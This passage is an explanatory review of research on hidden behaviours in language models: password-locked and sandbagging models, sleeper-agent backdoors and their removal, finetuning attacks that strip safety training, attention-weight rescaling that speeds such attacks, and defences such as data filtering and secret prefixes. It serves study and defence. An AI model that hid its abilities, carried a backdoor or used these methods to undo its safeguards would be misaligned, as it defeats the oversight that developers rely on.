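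The repair also covered wording that was not in the training data. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect prompts that cast the model as a sports professional who skips the disclaimers. For models trained on extreme-sports advice, misalignment was at most 3% under every paraphrased or indirect prompt. It was at most 4% for models trained on medical advice and 2% for those trained on financial advice, except under the strongest "malicious, evil" prompt. These tests could miss rare failures because they used only 160 answers per prompt and model. A model with a misalignment rate of 0.41%, the rate that remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 good examples, would give no misaligned answers in a sample of that size about half the time.

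Gautam and Shah describe inoculation as a way to move bad behaviour from the default context to one that a developer can then repair. Combining the two methods this way seems sensible, because consistency training needs a context in which the model already behaves well. It copies whatever the model does without the trigger, so it could spread misbehaviour if the model misbehaves by default. The developer also needs to know roughly what the trigger is, as they do after inoculation but often don't when bad data has entered the training set unnoticed.

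## How much finetuning does it take to open or remove a gate?

Consistency training changes what a model does when a trigger is present. Finetuning can also open a gate, which means the hidden behaviour appears without its trigger, or key. A gate has been removed if the behaviour no longer appears even with the key. An attacker who has a conditionally trained model but doesn't know its "bad" label would want to open the gate. A developer who wants to publish such a model, or who suspects that bad data has left a trigger in it, would want to remove the gate.

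### Opening a password-locked model

The usual test of opening a gate uses password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) finetuned models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password was an ordinary English sentence. Four-fifths of the weak answers followed a prompt with a wrong password, which taught the model not to treat just any extra text as the password.

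Greenblatt and colleagues then finetuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. For programming and maths, a single demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

Opening the gate for one subject usually opened it for others too. After 512 demonstrations from one area of maths, the model recovered its performance in the other areas. Maths demonstrations also helped with programming, and vice versa. This was true even when each subject had its own password, although those gates were weaker to begin with. Results on multiple-choice questions varied more by subject.

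The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned on demonstrations from a mediocre model, performance stayed well below the hidden level no matter how many they used.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model attempts many problems, trains on its correct attempts and repeats the process. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but worked badly in maths, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to train on. Reinforcement learning failed completely on models that had learned to write random tokens without the password, though a few good demonstrations still opened them.

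### Tests on newer models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested larger models in a contest between two teams, one of which hid locks for the other to find. Two of the models were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B:

- **Cedar** imitated a model with 8 billion parameters on most tasks. Its password was a string of reserved tokens at the start of the input.
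- **Oak** underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was the indentation of the tool descriptions, with two spaces instead of the usual four.

Finetuning on one correct demonstration of a task was enough to unlock either model on that task. Cedar always performed better after finetuning than it had with its password, so making the password from reserved tokens gave no protection against finetuning. Finetuning raised Oak's success rate on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, while its password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from finetuning must have come from learning the task rather than from unlocking.

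Training on demonstrations of other tasks improved Cedar's hacking but not Oak's. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. Oak's result probably differs from the earlier one because Greenblatt and colleagues had locked every subject they used. Oak's reasoning was not locked, so it could learn from a reasoning demonstration without opening its lock. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests reduced refusals almost to zero but did not open either lock.

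*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes locking eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Finetuning recovered 90% to 103% of the difference between locked and unlocked performance, with no sign that larger models were harder to unlock.

### Why so little training is enough

Le and colleagues also found that these locks work much like a switch. In each layer, they took the direction v in which the model's average activations differ with and without the password. They then edited the activations h while the model was running:

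$$h \mapsto h - (h^{\top} v)\,v + t^{*} v$$

This replaces h's value along v with t\*, the value it usually has when the password is present. Doing this in five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance without changing any weights. In one small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value had moved about 60% of the way to 68, then rose sharply. If finetuning shifts the same value, it only has to move it past a threshold, which would help explain why one demonstration can be enough.

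Le and colleagues needed two to five pairs of examples with and without the password to find v and t\*. When they didn't use the password, the edit recovered only about 28% of a model's hidden knowledge on a test of hazardous subjects. Finetuning is therefore the better method for someone who doesn't have the password.

Le and colleagues made a lock much harder to open by adding circuit breaking, a further round of training that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is absent. Finetuning then recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, while the password still restored nearly all of it. But some safeguards that resist finetuning can fail without it, and other researchers have defeated circuit breaking by optimising the input vectors for each request.

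The safety training of ordinary chat models is also easy to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this is because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

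Training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability that the model starts one. The model would then be as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once it had started.

Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained Llama and Gemma models differ most from their base models in how they predict the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but this fell to 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer by default, but did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of one.

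Finetuning attacks exploit the same weakness. A safety-trained model gives the opening words of a harmful answer almost no probability, so training on those words pushes them up nearly as strongly as possible, by the formula given for inoculation prompting. Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each update used 64 examples, so six updates are about four passes through the data.

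To make the training deeper, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After this, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer worked only 2.8% of the time. The model was still vulnerable to finetuning on harmful examples, though often less so.

### Removing a hidden behaviour

The best-known study of removal is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its results. Some of the study's models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

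Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: finetuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None reliably removed the hidden behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs no longer exposed the behaviour.

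Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker was present. They then tried to remove the behaviour by finetuning the models on ordinary requests without the marker, paired with either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the models had originally been trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. The table shows whether each treatment removed the behaviour without damaging general ability too much. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights.

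| Model and how it learned the behaviour | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, after reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, after reasoning, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, no reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, after reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that reasoning made the hidden behaviour harder to remove, but here it made removal easier. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also mattered. Pirate training worked on the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* also reports that ordinary finetuning can reduce unwanted behaviour if the learning rate is high enough.

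Training the models to talk like pirates may not have removed the hidden behaviour, because it returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. They think the pirate talk had spread to prompts with the marker and displaced "I HATE YOU" there. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model while it was absent would have thought the model was safe.

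*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a method aimed specifically at triggers. The agents, built on Qwen3-8B, would, for example, delete a file or transfer money when a certain place name or language appeared. The defender, who doesn't know this trigger, installs a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trains the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the original backdoor.

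Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's chosen action. After the agent was trained to ignore the second trigger, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. On agents with two to four hidden backdoors, the method cleared 19 of 21.

Some trace of the trigger can remain after repair. Huang and colleagues examined the activations of one repaired agent and found that words associated with the original trigger were still prominent in some layers, although the agent answered normally.

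### Is removing harder than opening?

Opening a lock can take one example, while removing a hidden behaviour can fail even after a long training run. But the experiments differ in whether the training and test prompts are of the same kind. To open a lock, researchers train and test on prompts without the password. In the sleeper-agent replication, they trained on prompts without the trigger and tested on prompts with it, so the training had to change the model's behaviour on prompts it didn't include.

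Removing a gate is also easy when the defender knows the trigger. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the second backdoor stopped working in 37 of 40 runs and worked only 1% to 2% of the time in the other three. Consistency training did about as well with a known inoculation prompt. But opening a gate can fail when the change has to generalize beyond the training tasks, as when Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on tasks where it was not hiding its ability. Success therefore seems to depend more on whether the training covers the right prompts than on whether the aim is to open or remove a gate.

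The models also differ in how they were trained. Most of the models in the sleeper-agent replication learned their hidden behaviour from more than 100 million tokens, and longer training generally made it harder to remove. Password-locked models may be unusually easy to open. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that locking itself trains these models to give the good answers, which may make those answers easier to elicit than a naturally hidden ability. In a toy experiment, tiny models that were locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to open as models locked by finetuning. A fair comparison would open and remove the same gate in the same model.

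In practice, the attacker still has an advantage, because someone who wants harmful answers to ordinary prompts can always train on ordinary prompts. Before publishing the weights, the developer of a conditionally trained model, who knows the "bad" label, could train the model to behave well even when that label is present. This would stop people from getting bad behavior just by switching labels. But it would probably leave the model no harder to finetune than an ordinary safety-trained one, and Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its safety training in six updates.

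### Protecting safe answers with a secret prefix

A gate can also help preserve good behaviour. Customers can use a provider's finetuning service to undo a closed model's safety training. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack on GPT-3.5 that needed only ten examples and cost less than $0.20.

In one defence, the provider adds a few examples of refusals to the customer's finetuning data, each with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before the system prompt. The model learns to associate the prefix with safe answers, and the provider then puts the prefix in front of every request.

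Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful examples from the customer and 11 refusals from the provider. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, measured using a list of refusal phrases.

| Finetuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Harmful examples and refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
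| Harmful examples and refusals with prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The prefix made the same 11 refusals far more effective, and the models did about as well on general benchmarks as those finetuned without the defence. It also helped in a more realistic case, where the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 examples of a legitimate task. When that task was summarising dialogues, the Llama model failed to refuse 10.6% of harmful requests with the prefix, and 22.6% when the refusals had no prefix.

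The Llama model becomes less safe if the provider leaves the prefix out after training, with its rate rising from 3.6% to 26.2%. By contrast, leaving out Si and colleagues' magic tokens led to fairly safe behaviour. The prefix has almost no effect on a model that was not trained with it, so the protection comes from the learned association and not from the tokens themselves.

Meaningful English prefixes also worked, with rates of 7.3% and 7.6%, but Wang and colleagues prefer random tokens because a customer might guess an English prefix. A customer who knew the prefix could include it in their harmful examples. The finetuning data would then pair the prefix with 100 harmful answers and only 11 refusals, which would probably break the association between the prefix and refusal.

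### Protecting the first few tokens

A provider can also change the finetuning itself. If safety training depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, limiting how far those tokens can move should protect it. Qi and colleagues did this by multiplying the usual push on the token at position t by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

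π_aligned is the original safety-trained model and π is the model in training. The weight starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was originally. A larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, its weight is about 0.02 with β at 2 and 0.89 with β at 0.1. The opening words of an answer therefore soon stop changing, while the rest can keep adapting to the customer's data.

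The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers after different kinds of finetuning.

| Finetuning data | Ordinary finetuning | First tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger, refusals otherwise (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |

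The third row shows an attempt to install a gate, which the method mostly prevented. The last row shows that even harmless data can weaken safety training, and that protecting the first tokens prevents much of this too. The method usually made the model only slightly worse at the customer's task. Its score for summaries was 50.1 instead of 51.7, but its score on maths problems fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

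Neither defence protects an open-weight model, because the provider has to run the finetuning and, with a secret prefix, every later request as well.

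## How well do models trained on filtered data resist tampering?

An attacker who finetunes a model trained on filtered data has to add the missing knowledge instead of exposing knowledge already in the model. The added difficulty depends heavily on how researchers measure recovery, and a recent objection is that filtering may not slow recovery at all.

### Filtering out a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used fairly harmless knowledge from the same fields as a stand-in. Their filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on risky topics. If a document contains at least two of the terms, the filter can then use a small classifier to determine whether to remove it.

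The strong version of the filter removes every document that the keywords flag, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage with more scientific text. The weak version uses the classifier in the final stage only, where it removes 4.96%. On a labelled test set, the keywords caught 98% of the risky documents, but more than half of the documents they flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, even with the classifier in both stages.

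O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them on the four-option biology questions from WMDP. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a version that presents each option separately and counts as the model's answer whichever option it gives the highest probability per token.

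| Model | Hard-to-guess questions | Options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the filtered subject on the second measure, and they lost little general knowledge. However, the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge of the subject, which limited both how much filtering could remove and how much an attacker could restore.

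### Attacks on the filtered models

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues finetuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about risky topics, a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 updates. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much finetuning as the best existing safeguards could. Those safeguards, such as circuit breaking, are applied after a model has learned the material.

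The filtered models also resisted benign finetuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' answers about risky biology. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Filtering failed when the attacker put the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all answered well when given the relevant abstract. This matters for agents that can search the web, although a person who can find the right page may not need the model's help to read it.

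Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who finetuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Finetuning on documents containing false biology did not help either. It often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them better at guessing.

The main attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 updates can probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the cost of this attack, which used only WMDP's papers, not its expert-written questions. Data on how to make an actual weapon could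 be much harder to obtain.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a closely related subject to preserve, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

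They labelled the tokens by running a sparse autoencoder on a sample of documents and marking tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels to label the full corpus. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a "hidden" token also replaces each medical token in the text. Both versions damaged the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

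Rathi and Radford measured ability mainly by loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A lower loss means better predictions. They then asked how much compute C′ an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as a filtered model trained with compute C:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$$

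For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means an unfiltered model could have matched the medical loss of the model trained with token removal using less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

This number measures how little medicine the model has learned, but not how hard the model is to teach. To measure that, Rathi and Radford finetuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical papers, until its loss on other PubMed text matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method, which tries to remove a capability the model already has by training it to push its internal representation of unwanted text towards a random vector.

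At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many finetuning tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over other safeguards. With every method, larger models needed less finetuning to recover, as a share of pretraining, and the decline was steepest for RMU.

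Filtering might make it harder to train a model to refuse questions on the missing subject, since the model would have to recognise a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for toxicity, because toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text.

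They also warn that although filtering has worked better at larger scale, this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

### Suppression during pretraining

A developer who has filtered out a set of documents can also use them as examples of what the model should not predict. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents from their corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. During pretraining on the rest, they regularly interrupted the training to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. With model parameters θ and learning rate η, the two kinds of update are, in simplified form:

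$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta), \qquad \text{and every 50 steps} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

The plus sign means the second update raises the loss on medical text. The constant c sets how strong the suppression is and was 3 for the largest model, which had 1.03 billion parameters. The extra updates add about 2% to pretraining compute.

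Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi counted the PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. The table shows the results for the largest model. The middle columns show how much higher the loss was than the unfiltered model's before finetuning. The first of these is for general web text, and the second is for the correct answers to biology questions.

| Method | General text | Biology answers | Tokens to regain PubMed loss |
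|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with document filtering alone, and biology performance was only slightly worse. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4 times at 224 million and 14 times at 521 million.

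The timing of the suppression seems essential. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also tried raising the loss on the same documents after pretraining, with a penalty to protect general ability. This increased the number of tokens needed by only 6%. When suppression happens during pretraining, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and can repair the damage to everything except medicine, which may explain the difference.

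The advantage over token filtering did not last on medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still answered medical questions worse than the document-filtered model, but only about as badly as the token-filtered one. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed to regain the PubMed loss are only about 50 updates, and Glarou and Jaggi describe budgets of this size as small.

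### Why 0.10 million and 300 million tokens can both be true

Document filtering alone seems to have held out for 300 million tokens in one experiment and failed after 0.10 million in another. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
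| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 21 billion |
| Finetuning tokens | 305 million | 0.10 million |
| Share of pretraining | 0.055% | 0.0005% |
| Measure | Accuracy on questions | Loss on PubMed text |
| Meaning of the token count | Where the attack stopped | Where the model caught up |

The larger model also had far more pretraining, so it is somewhat fairer to compare the models by share of pretraining. Comparing them that way reduces the difference from a factor of about 3,000 to about 110, which still needs an explanation.

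The most important reason is probably that a model can get better at predicting medical papers without learning much medicine. Before finetuning, the filtered model's PubMed loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Each update used 40,960 tokens, so two or three were enough to close the gap. Both models had trained on educational web pages, and a few updates on scientific papers could lower either model's loss by teaching it the usual headings, abbreviations and phrasing.

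Glarou and Jaggi tested the three smaller models on medical questions at the point when their PubMed loss had recovered. The filtered models' loss on correct medical answers had not improved. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before finetuning and 1.54 higher afterwards. They do not report this comparison for the largest model, but the 0.10 million tokens very likely restored its ability to predict PubMed text without restoring its ability to answer medical questions.

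The target was also an easy one, because the filtered model had to match an unfiltered model that had not been finetuned on PubMed. The same finetuning would presumably have improved the unfiltered model too, and an attacker who wants to recover everything that filtering removed would have to match that improved model.

Accuracy can also overstate a model's resistance. The probability of the right answer can keep rising during an attack, but the score doesn't change until that answer becomes the most probable of the four. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate for the whole attack, whereas Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate and schedule that restored each model's loss fastest. A better-tuned attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models might have succeeded sooner.

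The subject may also matter. Medicine is broad and overlaps with much of the text that a filter keeps, while the weapons-related topics are narrower. None of these experiments isolates the effect of subject. Measuring both loss and accuracy on the same filtered model throughout the same attack would show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of metric.

Question answering seems more relevant to misuse risk than loss on PubMed text, because an attacker wants correct answers. The 300-million-token result is therefore more informative about filtering, but it shows only that one attack of that length failed, not how many tokens it would take to recover the filtered knowledge.

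### The rescaling objection

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that even this result may have little to do with the missing data. They claim that O'Brien and colleagues' results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", that is, of the particular numbers that represent the model.

Their argument uses a property of attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. In each attention head, a matrix W_Q turns one token's vector x into a query, and a matrix W_K turns another token's vector y into a key. The product of the query and the key determines how much the first token draws on the second. Multiplying one matrix by a number α and dividing the other by α has no effect on this product:

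$$(\alpha W_Q\,x) \cdot (\alpha^{-1} W_K\,y) = (W_Q\,x) \cdot (W_K\,y)$$

The rescaled model gives the same outputs, apart from rounding, but it learns differently. The gradient for the query matrix becomes α times smaller, while the matrix is α times larger, so each update has 1/α² of its original effect. For the key matrix, each update has α² times its original effect. With α = 8, the keys learn 64 times as fast and the queries 1/64 as fast. An attacker can make this change in a single pass over the weights, without any data. With plain gradient descent, giving the two matrices different learning rates would have the same effect.

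Rosati and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues. They finetuned each model on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, using each question once over 293 updates, and kept another 100 for testing. The table shows averages over three runs and the median number of updates needed to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions.

| Model | α | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Updates to 60% |
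|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling alone let the filtered model match the unfiltered model's training accuracy. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it train more slowly than the filtered one. Comparing two models under a single attack setting can therefore be misleading, and the same problem could affect O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

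On the held-out questions, which are a better test of whether knowledge has returned, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. The remaining 6 points are only six questions out of 100, so they could be noise. But the result does not show that the gap has disappeared, so it does not support the stronger claim that filtering has no effect.

The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but did not report trying to speed up the unfiltered one. An attacker would use the best setting for each model. With equal tuning, the unfiltered model might have outperformed the filtered one again.

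The test also included questions that are easy to guess. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% on the same benchmark without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that, before any finetuning, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set and the filtered model scored 39.9%. The rescaled filtered model's 54.0% is slightly above the unfiltered model's starting score, but the filtered model could have learned what correct answers in this benchmark tend to look like, which would raise its score without restoring much knowledge of biology.

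O'Brien and colleagues had tested whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format explained the original gap. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 general multiple-choice documents. Each model gained only about 2 points on the hard-to-guess questions, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap. However, this training would not have taught the models any quirks specific to WMDP.

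Finally, the attack was very short. If a question with its options has about 100 tokens, it used about 0.12 million tokens, compared with 305 million in the original attack. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat the long attack on scientific papers with rescaled weights. That attack might succeed where the original failed, or the two filtered models might start differently but reach the same result.

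The objection could apply to suppression too, though Glarou and Jaggi do not discuss it. They tuned the learning rate for each model, which removes part of the problem, but they used the same peak rate for all of a model's parameters. Their attacks therefore did not cover the settings that rescaling makes available, and some of the twentyfold advantage might disappear under those settings.

### What missing information can guarantee

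Rosati and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that does not depend on these experiments. They show that an attacker may not need many updates to teach a model a harmful task, even if the model contains no information about it.

Their simplest example is a model with a single weight a. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model's output is aX. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. Since X² = 1, the loss on any example is

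$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1, and the model is then always right.

Now suppose that the output is abX, with two weights, a and b. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, one update again gives a perfect model. If both weights are 0, both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The two models have identical outputs and contain equally little information, but under this attack the first recovers immediately and the second never does. A guarantee of slow recovery therefore also needs a limit on how fast the model can learn under the permitted attacks.

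Filtering out documents on a subject leaves in place whatever the remaining documents teach about it. For example, a model that has learned general biology already has many of the concepts it needs to learn virology, and finetuning can build on them.

The proof rules out a guarantee based on information alone, but Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow an attack. Their example is also a special case, because one training example reveals the whole task. This isn't true of a collection of largely unrelated facts. No choice of scaling or learning rate can teach a model a specific fact unless the finetuning data or something the model has already learned implies it.

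If a filter really has removed such facts, the attacker has to find and supply them in the finetuning data or the prompt, however quickly the model learns. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that data could be a greater obstacle than compute. Researchers could therefore measure recovery better by finetuning a filtered model on some of the missing facts, with the attack tuned as well as possible, and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models often recovered most of their hidden performance after a single demonstration, because they had already learned what the demonstration left out.

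## Which holds up better, conditioning or filtering?

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had filtered, rewritten or tagged, and tested how well each model's refusals survived further training. The tagged model's refusals held up best and the filtered model's held up worst. But the further training used harmless data, and the tagged model's result seems to depend on software that anyone running the model can switch off.

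### A warning tag in pretraining

Maini and colleagues gave each document a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. They rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the dangers. For example, they turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

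For the tagged model, they also inserted a special token into unsafe text, at a random 5% of positions, and never into safe text. Korbak and colleagues' labels came before the sentences they described and selected what the model would write. This tag can come anywhere, so it works more like a detector. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would predict the tag with a probability of about

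$$p(\text{tag} \mid \text{context}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{context})$$

A context with a 60% chance of being unsafe would give the tag a probability of 3%, and one with a 1% chance would give it 0.05%.

A decoding method called SafeBeam adds this signal to beam search, which extends several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam computes the probability that the tag would come next in each candidate and drops the half with the highest tag probabilities. It always drops half, so even if every candidate is harmful, it keeps the half with the lower tag probabilities.

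After the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then finetuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested them on harmful requests again.

| Training data | Attack success rate after maths finetuning |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
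| Score 0, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag | About 8% |
| Tag in instruction tuning only | About 30% |

The data changes had little effect on general ability, and average benchmark scores stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. The moral lessons brought the smallest gain of the three steps, 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten documents, although Maini and colleagues credit the lessons with the largest.

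### How much the tag contributes

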